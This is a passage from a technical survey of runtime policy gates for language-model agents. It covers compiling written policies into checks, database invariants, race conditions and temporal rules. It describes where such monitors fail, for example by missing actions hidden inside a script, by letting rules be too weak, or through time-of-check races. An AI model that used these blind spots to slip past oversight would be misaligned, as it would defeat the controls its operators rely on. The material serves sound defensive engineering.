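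An expert can write the policy herself, but NOMOS can enforce only what its fixed list of predicates can express. This leaves part of the translation to a programmer, who has to write the predicates and the code behind them before the compiler can use them. A refund rule with a running total, for example, would not compile until someone wrote a predicate that adds up earlier refunds. Yu and colleagues met this limit with a policy for an agent in a workplace chat program, where the compiler couldn't express the rules about web links until they extended the list.

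### Defects that a program can find

An online shop's policy in the same benchmark requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation by finding the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model translated this as a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The rule also blocks `find_user_id_by_email` and its counterpart for names and postcodes, which are the agent's only means of authenticating anyone. With this rule in the gate, the agent could never have used any tool.

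Finding the deadlock doesn't require understanding the policy, because NOMOS has a small table of the tools that can satisfy each predicate. The resolve pass finds the two lookup tools listed under authentication and removes them from the tools that the rule blocks. The repaired rule still requires authentication before the agent can use ten other tools.

A second table lists the arguments each predicate reads, so the compiler can compare them with the arguments each tool accepts. Using these tables and the tool descriptions, the resolve pass found the following defects.

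| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no tool in the domain can do | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed to particular ones | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

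All these candidates named real tools, and none would have looked obviously wrong in a list. One airline candidate would have made the agent ask for the customer's approval before checking a flight's status. Another would have made it wait for authentication, although the airline domain has no authentication tool.

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became rules. These fractions understate the model's performance because the five extraction runs mostly proposed the same rules. Merging duplicates removed 42 of the airline candidates and 45 of the retail ones.

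Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the checks by drawing a new set of candidates and compiling it with the checks on and off. With every check off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work. All the rules could work with every check on, but the experiment didn't test whether they had the intended meaning.

The checks were still necessary when a stronger model extracted the rules. A frontier model proposed 91 candidate rules for the airline domain, and six of them referred to an argument that the tool doesn't take. One of its finished rules required authentication before a call to any of the 14 airline tools, so it would have refused every call. NOMOS removed that rule because the gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file.

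The deadlock check examines each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and it loaded without a warning.

A mismatched argument name can also make a rule too weak. In the version of NOMOS for banking and office tools, one predicate reads an argument named `recipient`, but some email tools name theirs `recipients`. A prohibition with this predicate never matches a call to those tools, so the gate allows every email they send. An additional check compares the names to detect the mismatch and substitutes a broader predicate that the tool can supply.

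That repair makes the rule work but changes its meaning, because the broader predicate drops the original's exemption for recipients who appear in the transaction history. In the workplace chat tests, the repaired rules stopped the remaining attacks, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks dropped from 57.1% to 14.3%. An engineer should treat such a repair as a proposal and show the expert which additional actions it would block.

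### Replaying rules on recorded sessions

Some rules pass every static check but still refuse the wrong calls. To find them, Yu and colleagues run the compiled rules over recordings of an agent working without a gate. They use only the sessions that the benchmark scored as successful, and count how many calls each rule would have refused. A rule that would have refused nearly every call to a tool in these sessions is probably faulty.

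The replay exposed one such rule during the development of NOMOS on a telecom company's policy. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful sessions (95.9%).

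The same predicate also guarded the tool that resumes a customer's phone line. It blocked none of 44 calls to that tool, and the restriction made sense because a customer with an overdue bill shouldn't get the line back yet. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this restriction too, so Yu and colleagues make repairs separately for each combination of rule and tool.

The test needs no model calls, and the recordings already exist if the company has tested its agent. But it treats passing the benchmark as a sign that the agent's calls were legitimate, which isn't always true. Of 239 retail sessions that passed the benchmark, 52 broke at least one of the researchers' hand-written rules.

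NOMOS flags a combination of rule and tool when the rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful sessions. No airline or retail rule reached that level, although the airline's confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 booking calls. The test can't be applied to a rule for a tool that the agent never used in a successful session, such as the one for sending compensation certificates. It also can't detect a rule that allows too much, because it only counts refusals.

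Corners, the company behind NOMOS, has published the policies, the compiled rules and the compilation reports, but not the compiler, the prompt or the code that evaluates the predicates. Outsiders can therefore check whether the published rules match the policies, but they can't repeat the translation to see how often it goes wrong.

### Tests, proofs and reviews

Other systems do more to validate a translation, and each of their methods catches errors that a comparison with the tool list would miss.

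Zwerdling and colleagues' system, as described by Yu and colleagues, compiles a policy into guard code for each tool. A language model also writes examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it. The system turns these examples into tests and regenerates the code until the tests pass. This catches guard code that runs without errors but gives the wrong verdict on a known case, though each repair requires extra model calls. The final code is then scored on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

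The generated tests share MENTOR's weakness. A model that applies the $100 limit to each payment separately will probably label a second $90 refund as compliant, so the faulty code will pass. The hand-written tests are a better safeguard because a person who knows the policy can write them without looking at the translation. The guards also receive no conversation history, according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), so they can't check whether a customer agreed to a change.

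*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python and, separately, a contract for it. The contract is a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}, meaning that if condition P holds before the function f runs, condition Q holds afterwards. A program called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function or the contract.

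A proof covers every input that satisfies P, including ones that no tester would think of. But it shows only that the function satisfies the contract, and a model wrote both from the same request. If both use the per-payment reading of the refund rule, Nagini will prove that the function enforces the wrong limit. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the proof depends on the user checking by hand that the contract matches what she intended.

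Before testing and proof, VeriGuard uses a model to find ambiguities and unstated assumptions in the draft and ask the user about them. This step may do more than the later ones to preserve the rule's meaning. Asking whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order, for example, would expose the mistake. When no user is available, VeriGuard selects the most plausible interpretation itself, which removes the benefit where the policy is unclear.

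Miculicich and colleagues measured how much each step helped stop attacks on agents. Attack success averaged 53.5% without a defence and 9.97% with only the first generated policy. The rate had already fallen to 0% before they added the proof, so the experiment couldn't show whether the proof improved security further.

VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to extract the values that the proven function needs from the agent's text. In an example in its own prompt, the text asks for an email to alex@example.com and to "Dona Jhonson", and the sample answer gives Dona's address as dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. If the model did the same at run time, a rule against emailing people outside the company would test an invented address, and the proof would not catch the error.

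FORGE, which first appeared as PCAS, has a model translate the policy into Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. For example, given that someone approved a refund and that this person is a manager, a rule might derive that the refund is approved. Yu and colleagues report that people review the result and that further checks test it for coverage and entailment against the original clauses. Going by their names, the coverage check looks for clauses that no rule represents, and the entailment check tests whether a rule follows from its clause. FORGE can also detect rules that contradict each other or are redundant.

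Coverage checks look for missing rules, which tests and proofs of existing rules don't reveal. The manual review takes an expert's time for every version of the policy, and people misread formal rules too often for it to be the only safeguard. Yu and colleagues note that FORGE's developers don't report how often their checks find defects, so it is hard to judge whether the checks are worth the effort.

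A readable Datalog rule can also depend on a crude test that isn't visible in the rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that FORGE's published airline policy checks some facts about the conversation by searching for words from a prepared list. If the list of confirmations contained only "yes" and "confirm", a customer who wrote "go ahead" would not count as having agreed. A reviewer who read only the rule would miss this.

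### Translating policies into Cedar

Cedar, Amazon's access-control language, comes with tools that automatically find mistakes in policies. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use these tools to check policies written by a language model. Their software first derives a schema, a list of valid actions and data types, from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then writes Cedar policies from the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents. Cedar's tools check the policies for grammar errors, mismatches with the schema, conflicts and vacuous policies. If they find a problem, the model gets up to three retries.

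The Cedar language has been verified with theorem provers, which gives users good reason to trust that its engine applies a policy as written. This verification doesn't cover whether the policy matches what the hospital or airline meant. To check that, Mondl and colleagues use a second critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the policies with the source text and scores them against a rubric.

Evidence from planning problems suggests that such critics can be unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. Its feedback could also make translations worse. In one set of puzzles, the share of translations that matched the correct answer fell from 66.7% in the first drafts to 56.7% after the repair rounds. This was a small audit of a different and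 weaker model, so Gemini may well do better, but Mondl and colleagues report no comparable audit.

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through the Cedar policies that the pipeline generated and counted the sessions those policies would have blocked. Among the ordinary sessions in which the 23 hand-coded rules had left no violations, the agent tried to write data in 86, and the Cedar policies would have blocked 85 of those.

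Mondl and colleagues interpret this as broader coverage of the policy, but a translation that refused every write would score even higher. Two of the generated rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing, fired 416 times each, far more than most of the others. The study measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job, so its results don't show whether the translation is faithful or much too strict. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch the protection off.

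Cedar also evaluates each request without any memory of earlier ones. A rule such as "authenticate before changing an order" therefore needs another program to record that authentication has happened and pass this fact to Cedar. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

Commercial services have started to offer this kind of translation. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, includes a guide to writing policies in natural language, which Mondl and colleagues consulted in February 2026. They don't report how accurate the service is. Their own company, Sondera, has open-sourced the software that enforces Cedar policies on agents. Buyers of any such product most need to know how often its policies refuse legitimate work or miss a clause, and they can't learn this from a guarantee that the output is valid Cedar.

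### Errors that only the expert can see

A program can find a mistranslated rule when the translation conflicts with something on record, such as a tool's arguments, another rule, a test case or a past session. If the translation fits all of these but differs from what the company meant, the program has nothing to check it against.

The airline rule about basic economy, for example, blocks every use of the tool that changes a reservation's flights. Customers also use this tool to upgrade their cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy allows even for basic economy. The rule passed all the static checks, and the replay test didn't flag it. Yu and colleagues found the problem only when they had another model review individual refusals and then checked its verdicts. Three of the refusals that the model disputed were wrong, as was a fourth that it had endorsed because it misread the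 clause in the same way. The hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it. Someone who handles airline bookings would probably notice the mistake as soon as they saw a refused upgrade.

Translations can also be too weak, which is just as hard to notice. A travel policy that Yu and colleagues wrote allows the agent to create a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checks only that the user asked for some change, so a request to send an email is enough to permit an unrelated event. Another compilation of the same policy produced a stricter rule that does check the title. Both versions pass the static checks, and which one the company gets depends on chance.

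Translation can also drop part of a clause. The airline's agent must list the details of an action and then get an explicit yes from the customer. The compiled rule checks only for the yes, so a customer could agree to a change that the agent never described. The original sentence stays attached to the rule, so a reader could think the gate enforces all of it.

The compiler can also miss whole clauses. It extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and it produced no rule for the retail clause about where a refund may go. Yu and colleagues estimated this gap by comparing the compiled rules with their hand-written ones. The compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules refused, and 153 of the 190 retail calls. Software could easily list the clauses that led to no rule, but the expert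 would have to decide which matter, since some may only give background information or advice on tone.

Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. If a customer says yes to three changes that the agent has just described, the airline's policy could mean that this covers all three or that the agent needs a new yes before each one. NOMOS requires a new yes each time. On that strict reading, the agent without a gate broke the policy in about two-thirds of its changes, compared with only 36.8% if one yes could cover the whole batch. Better translation can't settle this, because only the airline can decide which reading it intends.

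The compiler could at least help find such questions. It already runs the extraction five times and discards the readings that lose the vote, which were three airline candidates and one retail candidate. When one reading allows a call that another refuses, it could use TiCoder's method and show the expert that call before discarding either reading. For the calendar rule, it might describe a user who asked only for an email and an agent that also tries to book a meeting, then ask whether the gate should allow the booking.

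## Turning a formal condition into a check on each operation

An invariant describes a whole state, such as every balance in a bank or every row in a customer table, but a gate has to allow or block a single operation before it takes effect. If the gate tested the whole invariant on the state that the operation would produce, then in a table with ten million customers it would count every customer's current rows each time one of them moved house.

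### From the whole table to one customer

Suppose the invariant is that no account has a negative balance, and an agent proposes to withdraw 50 from account x. The invariant will hold after the withdrawal exactly when balance(x) − 50 and every other balance are at least zero. This condition on the state before the withdrawal is called the withdrawal's weakest precondition for the invariant.

In symbols, let D be the current state, U the operation and D^U the state that U produces. A condition P is the weakest precondition of U for an invariant I if, for every state D,

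D satisfies P ⇔ D^U satisfies I.

"Weakest" means that P is no stricter than necessary. A gate that blocked all withdrawals would also prevent negative balances, but it would stop legitimate withdrawals too.

A compiler can find P by replacing every balance(x) in the invariant with balance(x) − 50. *Automatic Generation of Simplified Weakest Preconditions for Integrity Constraint Verification* (Aït-Bouziad, Guessarian and Vieille, 2017) gives the corresponding rules for databases. For an insertion, the compiler replaces "this row is in the table" with "this row is in the table or is the new row". For a deletion, the replacement is "this row is in the table and is not the deleted row".

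Substitution alone saves little work, because the condition still covers every other account. But if we assume the invariant held before the withdrawal, we don't need to recheck the other accounts, because the withdrawal doesn't change them, and the test shrinks to balance(x) ≥ 50. Martinenghi (2024), in *Simplified integrity checking for an expressive class of denial constraints*, calls the shorter test a conditional weakest precondition, because it has to give the same result as the full test only on states that already satisfy the invariant. Researchers have worked on deriving such tests automatically since the 1980s.

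Martinenghi works through a table of books in which no ISBN may have two titles. The same steps give the test for inserting a customer row. Suppose the agent wants to insert a new row n for customer k, marked as current. "Exactly one current row" has two halves, and the first is that no customer has two. As a forbidden pattern, this is

current(K, V) and current(K, W) and V ≠ W,

where K stands for any customer and V and W for any rows. After the insertion, a row is current for K if it was current before, or if K is k and the row is n. Substituting this for both occurrences of "current" produces four patterns that the gate would have to rule out:

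1. V and W are both old rows. This is the original pattern, and the invariant excluded it before the insertion, so the compiler drops it.
2. V is an old row and W is n. This happens if k already has a current row.
3. V is n and W is an old row. This repeats the previous pattern with the names swapped.
4. V and W are both n. This is impossible, because V and W must differ.

The gate therefore only needs to check whether customer k already has a current row. With an index on the customer key, the database reads only a few rows, however large the table is.

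The second half of the rule is that every customer in the table has at least one current row. Inserting a current row can't break that, so it needs no test. Marking a row as no longer current can, so the gate has to look for another current row for the same customer. Checks for "at least one" conditions can be simplified less than other checks. Aït-Bouziad and colleagues give the example of a table that must never be empty. Before a deletion, the gate must find another row, and knowing that the table wasn't empty before doesn't help. They exclude such conditions from their method, while Martinenghi's handles them. In the customer table, the search is still small because the rule applies to each customer separately.

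The date rules become simpler to check in the same way, since the gate only has to compare a new row with the same customer's other rows. For a travel agent's budget, the invariant is that committed charges total no more than the limit. If the gate keeps a running total, it can check each new charge with one addition and one comparison.

Some rules are hard to convert this way. Suppose nobody may approve a payment for anyone above them in the company, however many levels up. Following a chain of managers of unknown length requires recursion, and Aït-Bouziad and colleagues note that once the rules allow recursion, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given update program preserves a constraint. An engineer can still write a check for a particular rule like this, but can't rely on a compiler to derive a short one.

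### Tables that already contain errors

The derivation assumes that the tables contain no violations before the update, which is rarely true in practice. Decker and Martinenghi (2024), in *Don't go gaga with GIGO*, show that this matters less than database researchers had long believed. They split a rule into cases, such as the rule for customer C-1042 and for customer C-2001. With many known simplification methods, if the short test passes, every case that held before the update still holds after it, even if other cases were already broken.

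Suppose an old import left customer C-2001 with two current rows. A gate that tested the whole invariant would refuse every write to the table until someone repaired that customer's rows. The short test for C-1042 never reads C-2001's rows, so ordinary work can continue without adding new errors.

Some valid simplifications fail when the data already violates the rule. Decker and Martinenghi construct one for the rule that a table must stay empty. Every insertion breaks this rule, so if the table is assumed to start empty, any test that always refuses insertions into an empty table counts as correct. One such test allows an insertion if the table already contains something, so a table with one wrong entry can receive a second.

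A test can also become too strict if the compiler simplifies it too far. On a clean table, "customer k has no current row" and "customer k is not in the table" are equivalent, because every customer in the table has a current row. But if an earlier error deleted a customer's current row, the first test would allow an agent to restore it and the second would block the repair. For a table with a history of bad loads, the first test is better.

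### A correct change that needs two writes

The test for inserting a current row has an awkward consequence. Every existing customer already has a current row, so the gate will refuse a new one for anybody except a new customer. Yet the warehouse records a move by closing one row and inserting another, and neither write is acceptable alone. For C-1042's move from Leeds to York, the counts are:

| Order of the writes | Current rows at the start | After the first write | After the second write |
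|---|---|---|---|
| Close Leeds, then insert York | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insert York, then close Leeds | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent inserts York first, the two rows also overlap, because the Leeds row still runs until further notice. *The Missing Layer* guarantees that the runtime rejects every violating write. Taken literally, this guarantee would prevent the agent from ever recording a customer's change of address.

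One remedy is to check at commit. The agent makes both writes inside a database transaction, which keeps them invisible to other users until it commits. The gate records which customers the transaction has touched and tests their rows at the end. If the test fails, the database undoes both writes. SQL databases already let a designer postpone some kinds of constraint to the end of a transaction.

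Decker and Martinenghi call a test on the old state a pre-test and a test on the new state a post-test. A pre-test never has to undo anything, while a post-test needs enough bookkeeping to restore the old state. Restoring it is routine inside one database, but it doesn't work for an agent that emailed the customer between the two writes, because no rollback can recall the email. *Atomix* (2026) makes the same point about agents that save checkpoints. Going back to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo an email, a booking or an update to someone else's system.

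Several 2026 systems therefore extend the transaction beyond the database. *Atomix* holds back irreversible effects until the transaction commits. *Cordon* (2026) does the same for a whole task, treating the agent's local changes and external effects as one transaction. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task commits only if it meets its conditions and preserves all the invariants. Otherwise the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them, for example by cancelling a flight booking. Compensation is weaker than rollback, since the airline may keep a cancellation fee.

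If effects are held back until the commit, an agent that needs a booking reference to write an itinerary can't get one, because the booking hasn't been made yet. Long transactions can also block other users, because a database may lock rows while the language model is producing its next step. Someone other than the agent should probably decide how long a transaction may stay open.

The other remedy is to replace the two writes with one compound operation. The agent gets a tool such as `move_customer`, which takes a customer, a city and a date and makes both writes itself. Aït-Bouziad and colleagues' rule for a sequence works backwards from the end:

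wp(close; insert) = wp(close, wp(insert)).

Inserting the York row requires that C-1042 has no current row at that moment. Before the close, this means that C-1042 has no current row other than the one the tool is about to close. The invariant guarantees this as long as the tool always closes the current row, so the number of current rows needs no runtime test. The remaining conditions are that the moving date comes after the start of the Leeds row, and that the Leeds row is the open-ended one, which the three invariants don't require.

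Aït-Bouziad and colleagues give a smaller example of a check that isn't needed at runtime. Suppose everything in table p must also be in table q, and a program always inserts the same item into both. The program can't break the rule whatever the item is, so a compiler can prove it safe once and leave the test out of every run. When the compiler can't prove a program safe, the gate can run the shortened test instead.

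A compound operation can't leave a customer half moved. But a developer has to write a separate operation for every legitimate kind of change, including spelling corrections, merged duplicates and closed accounts, and the agent has to lose its direct write access to the table. A check at commit also covers combinations of writes that no developer foresaw. For a warehouse, it seems reasonable to use compound tools for routine changes and also check every commit, which would catch mistakes in the tools as well.

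### Two charges at the same moment

All of these tests assume that nothing changes between the check and the operation. Suppose a traveller's budget is 1,000 and the agent has already committed 700. Two parallel copies of the agent each propose a charge of 200, one for a hotel and one for a train.

| Step | Hotel charge | Train charge | Committed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the total, 700 | | 700 |
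| 2 | | reads the total, 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 700 + 200 = 900, passes | 700 + 200 = 900, passes | 700 |
| 4 | executes | | 900 |
| 5 | | executes | 1,100 |

Each check was correct when the gate made it, but the budget was still exceeded. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the classic version in operating systems. A privileged program checks that a user may open the file at some path, and then opens it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one, so the program opens a file it never checked.

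Agents make such gaps common. Their harnesses run several copies at once, and *Atomix* reports that some start several plans in parallel and keep only the best one, which can leave the losing plans' effects behind. A web page can also change after an agent reads it but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found this race in ten open-source browser agents. Asking a person for approval widens the gap. The travel specification in *The Missing Layer* allows 60 seconds for it, which is enough time for many other charges.

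The gate tests whether committed + reserved + new ≤ 1,000 and, if so, immediately reserves the new amount. Once the hotel charge has reserved 200, the train charge would bring the total to 700 + 200 + 200 = 1,100, so the gate refuses it. The test and the reservation must happen in a single step, for example in one database statement that raises the reserved amount only if the sum stays within the limit. Otherwise both charges could still pass the test before either amount is reserved.

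A successful payment turns the reservation into a committed charge, and a failed one releases it. If the payment service doesn't reply, the gate should keep the reservation until the outcome is known. *Atomix* adapts an older protocol of this kind, Try-Confirm-Cancel. Reservations occasionally cause false refusals. If the traveller's bank declines the hotel charge, the gate will have refused a train ticket that the budget could have covered.

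**Serialization.** The gate can also handle the charges one at a time. The train charge then waits until the hotel charge has finished, reads a total of 900, and fails. Ordinary database transactions don't guarantee this, because at the weaker settings that many databases use by default, both transactions can read 700, insert separate charge records and commit. Under the strictest setting, serializable, the result must match what running the transactions one after another in some order would produce, and the database aborts a transaction if necessary. Waiting is simple and safe, but one slow payment service can delay every charge on the same budget.

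**Rechecking at execution.** The gate can repeat the test immediately before the charge goes out, and must do so after a pause for approval because the total may have changed. But this only shortens the time between the check and the charge. If both charges recheck at the same moment, both read 700 and both pass. *Atomicity for Agents* describes the established remedy of combining the check and the use in one operation, so that nothing can come between them.

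A common way to do this is to record a version number along with the total and let the charge proceed only if the number is still the same. This can refuse charges that are within budget. If a taxi fare of 50 has raised the total to 750, the version has changed, but a charge of 200 still fits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) is a study of the precision of such guards. The gate can avoid the false refusal by testing the budget again with the new total before refusing the charge.

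For money, reservation looks like the best default, because it holds the budget without making one charge wait for another company's server. In the customer table, if two loaders try to move C-1042 out of Leeds and both find the Leeds row current, each may insert a new current row. A uniqueness rule on the customer key that applies only to current rows makes the database reject the second insertion.

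### Rules about what has already happened

Current balances and rows don't show whether the agent acted in the right order. Suppose a warehouse agent may load a source file only after validating it. A compiler can turn this rule, which has the form "B only after A", into a small state machine, a program that records which of a few states it is in and changes state when certain events occur.

The machine for one file has two states, "unvalidated" at the start and "validated". A successful validation moves it from the first to the second. The gate refuses to load the file while the machine is in the first state. No other operation changes the state. Here is a session with a file called july.csv:

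| Operation | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the file | unvalidated | refuse | unvalidated |
| 2. Validate it; the validator reports bad dates | unvalidated | allow | unvalidated |
| 3. Edit the dates | unvalidated | allow | unvalidated |
| 4. Validate it again; the file passes | unvalidated | allow | validated |
| 5. Load the file | validated | allow | validated |

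The machine has to wait for the validator's result, because calling the validator doesn't show that the file is valid. Each file also needs its own machine, or validating july.csv would clear august.csv as well. The gate can then discard the rest of the trace, since one state per file contains everything this rule depends on.

Writing the rule as a machine also reveals that it doesn't cover edits made after validation. If the agent edits july.csv again after operation 4, the state remains "validated" and the gate will load a file whose final form nobody has checked. The expert probably meant that validation must come after the last edit. Adding a transition from "validated" back to "unvalidated" on every edit fixes this.

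### How VIGIL uses a solver

The VIGIL system (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles rules of this kind without building a machine for each one. It enforces the written instructions that come with agent "skills", which are installable packages of tools, scripts and directions.

The paper's main example is software that finds moving objects in a car's dashcam video. The camera moves too, so the agent first estimates the camera's motion, M. It then uses M to align the frames and produces a mask that marks the moving objects. The policy requires the agent to validate an intermediate result such as M before another step uses it. In the recorded run, the agent skips this and validates only the final mask. Each call looks fine on its own because the mask has the right format, but the mask depends on M, which was never checked.

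VIGIL first converts each tool call into an event that records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and limited information about its output. The same rule then covers reading a file, whether the agent uses a shell command or a dedicated tool. VIGIL turns the ordered events into a list of facts. In the dashcam run, the facts include that event 3 produced M and that event 5 used M.

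VIGIL treats this list as complete, so if the list has no validation of M, VIGIL treats M as unvalidated. Checking a precondition requires this assumption, because a violation is the absence of a required earlier step. The assumption fails when the trace doesn't record an action. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required an integrity check in between. Both actions took place inside the script, so the trace contained neither, and VIGIL missed the violation.

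The policy language has six ready-made forms:

- an event never happens;
- one event requires another before it;
- one event requires another after it;
- one event requires another within the next few steps;
- whatever an event leaves open is resolved by the end of the run;
- after a trigger, an event is forbidden until something else has happened.

The last form fits the July file because, after an edit, the agent must validate the file again before loading it. The dashcam rule uses the second form with a variable x, so the agent must have validated the same x it now uses.

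Since the trace is finite, VIGIL can write such a rule out in full, with one condition for each event. The condition for event 5 is

event 5 uses M → (event 1 validates M) or (event 2 validates M) or (event 3 validates M) or (event 4 validates M).

VIGIL then passes the facts and all the conditions of one policy statement to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If they can, the run complies with the statement. Here they can't, because the facts make the left side of the condition true and all four alternatives false. The solver also returns a minimal unsatisfiable core, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. In this case the core contains only the condition for event 5. Each condition belongs to one event, so VIGIL can identify which call to block.

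When VIGIL runs live, it makes this query before the pending call takes effect. A rule that requires a later event can't be decided at that point, so Li and colleagues check it when the run ends.

The facts fix every value in the formula, so an ordinary loop over the events should reach the same verdict as the solver. The solver lets Li and colleagues use one procedure for every form of rule, and it produces the explanation along with the verdict. This stage took 0.27 seconds on average over 152 recorded runs. A language model took another 4.05 seconds to turn the written specification into policy statements.

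Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled policy for reuse, which would remove most of that delay. But the compiler takes its vocabulary from the actions and values in the current run, so a stored policy could lack the name of a tool that the agent starts using later. A prohibition that doesn't name the tool won't stop the agent from using it.

### Contracts and verified plans

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) extends this basic check. It compiles temporal rules into state machines and divides each rule into an assumption and a guarantee. For a refund agent, the assumption might be that the company's policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit. The monitor blocks the operation if either one fails, and can report whether the agent broke its guarantee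 or its environment did not meet the assumption.

The monitor blocks only when no continuation of the session could satisfy the rule. If every refund must have a receipt and the agent has just paid a refund, the receipt is still due but the rule isn't broken yet, so the session continues. If the session ends without a receipt, the verdict becomes a failure. For limits such as "at most three refunds", the monitor keeps a counter outside the state machine and passes in only whether the count is within the limit, so the machine stays small however large the numbers get. Xiao and colleagues can also run the same machines on recordings of past sessions, so a company can check those sessions against the rules it enforces on new ones.

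*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies its checks earlier. The agent has to write a plan before it calls any tool, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks that each call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a policy rule. In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel it if that was within the last 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan leaves out that check, so Dafny rejects it and the agent has to repair it before taking any action.

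A check on single operations can't look ahead like this, so it would stop the cancellation, but possibly after the agent had taken other steps that depend on it. He and colleagues still need a gate, because the agent may depart from its plan and the verifier sometimes fails to prove the whole plan within the allowed number of attempts. Their monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests the rules again. When it blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another permitted route.

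### What the gate can answer

Many rules need none of this machinery. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, has about the simplest useful form, in which a rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. They begin with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day find a colleague with the same name. The rule is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
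trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger sets when the rule is evaluated, here just before any transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check is true when the recipient isn't a family member. A rule may have several checks and takes effect only if all of them are true. The last part specifies what happens then. Here, the user has to approve or stop the transfer.

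A programmer or a language model writes each check separately, as a small function. The definition allows this function to read the session so far, but the rule language can't express "only after". An engineer who needs the rule about july.csv has to make the function itself keep track of earlier operations, and the expert who reads the rule won't see that code.

AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it plan a correction. More generally, a gate can respond to a proposed operation in these four ways.

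**Allow.** The operation runs unchanged. For a rule about history, the gate also has to update its record once the result arrives.

The runtime can **refuse** to run the operation. In AgentSpec, "stop" ends the whole task, which suits a robot about to pour water over a laptop. In many other cases, refusing the one call and returning an error is enough. The error should identify the rule and the reason, as VIGIL's does.

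**Substitute.** The gate runs a different operation in place of the one the agent proposed. The travel specification in *The Missing Layer* removes the user's name, email address and passport number from every query sent to an outside search service. Removing a name from a hotel search does no harm, but reducing a charge of 400 to the 300 left in the budget would satisfy the invariant and leave the hotel only partly paid. Substitution is therefore safest where the expert has specified exactly what may change. The new operation must also pass every check.

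**Ask a person.** The gate holds the operation until someone approves it. The approval should apply only to that exact operation, including its amount and recipient, or the agent could get approval for one payment and make another. If nobody answers within the time limit, the gate refuses the operation. If someone approves, the gate has to check the budget again before releasing the payment.

Several rules with different responses can also apply to the same operation. Wang and colleagues define AgentSpec so that every rule that takes effect applies its response in turn. A gate that protects money or records is easier to reason about if responses have a fixed order of priority, in which a refusal overrides a request for approval. Otherwise a traveller could approve a charge that the budget forbids.

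## What a runtime check can and cannot guarantee

A gate has to decide before an operation runs, so it can use only the trace so far and the operation the agent has just proposed. That isn't enough information to check some rules, however carefully the expert words them and however accurately the compiler translates them.

### Safety and liveness

Rules differ in whether a violation ever becomes certain. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) drew the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property forbids some bad event, and any violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired afterwards. "No refund over $100 without approval" is a safety property, because the violation is certain once the money leaves without approval. A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, as in "every refund gets a receipt". A customer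 with no receipt today may still get one tomorrow, so no finite record can prove that the company has broken the rule.

Let P be the set of infinite traces that a rule permits. A finite trace is a bad prefix if no continuation of it belongs to P.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if no finite trace is a bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay each approved refund exactly once" requires that the agent never pay a refund twice (safety) and that it eventually pay each one (liveness). A gate can enforce only the safety part, by blocking a second payment, because it can't make the agent pay.

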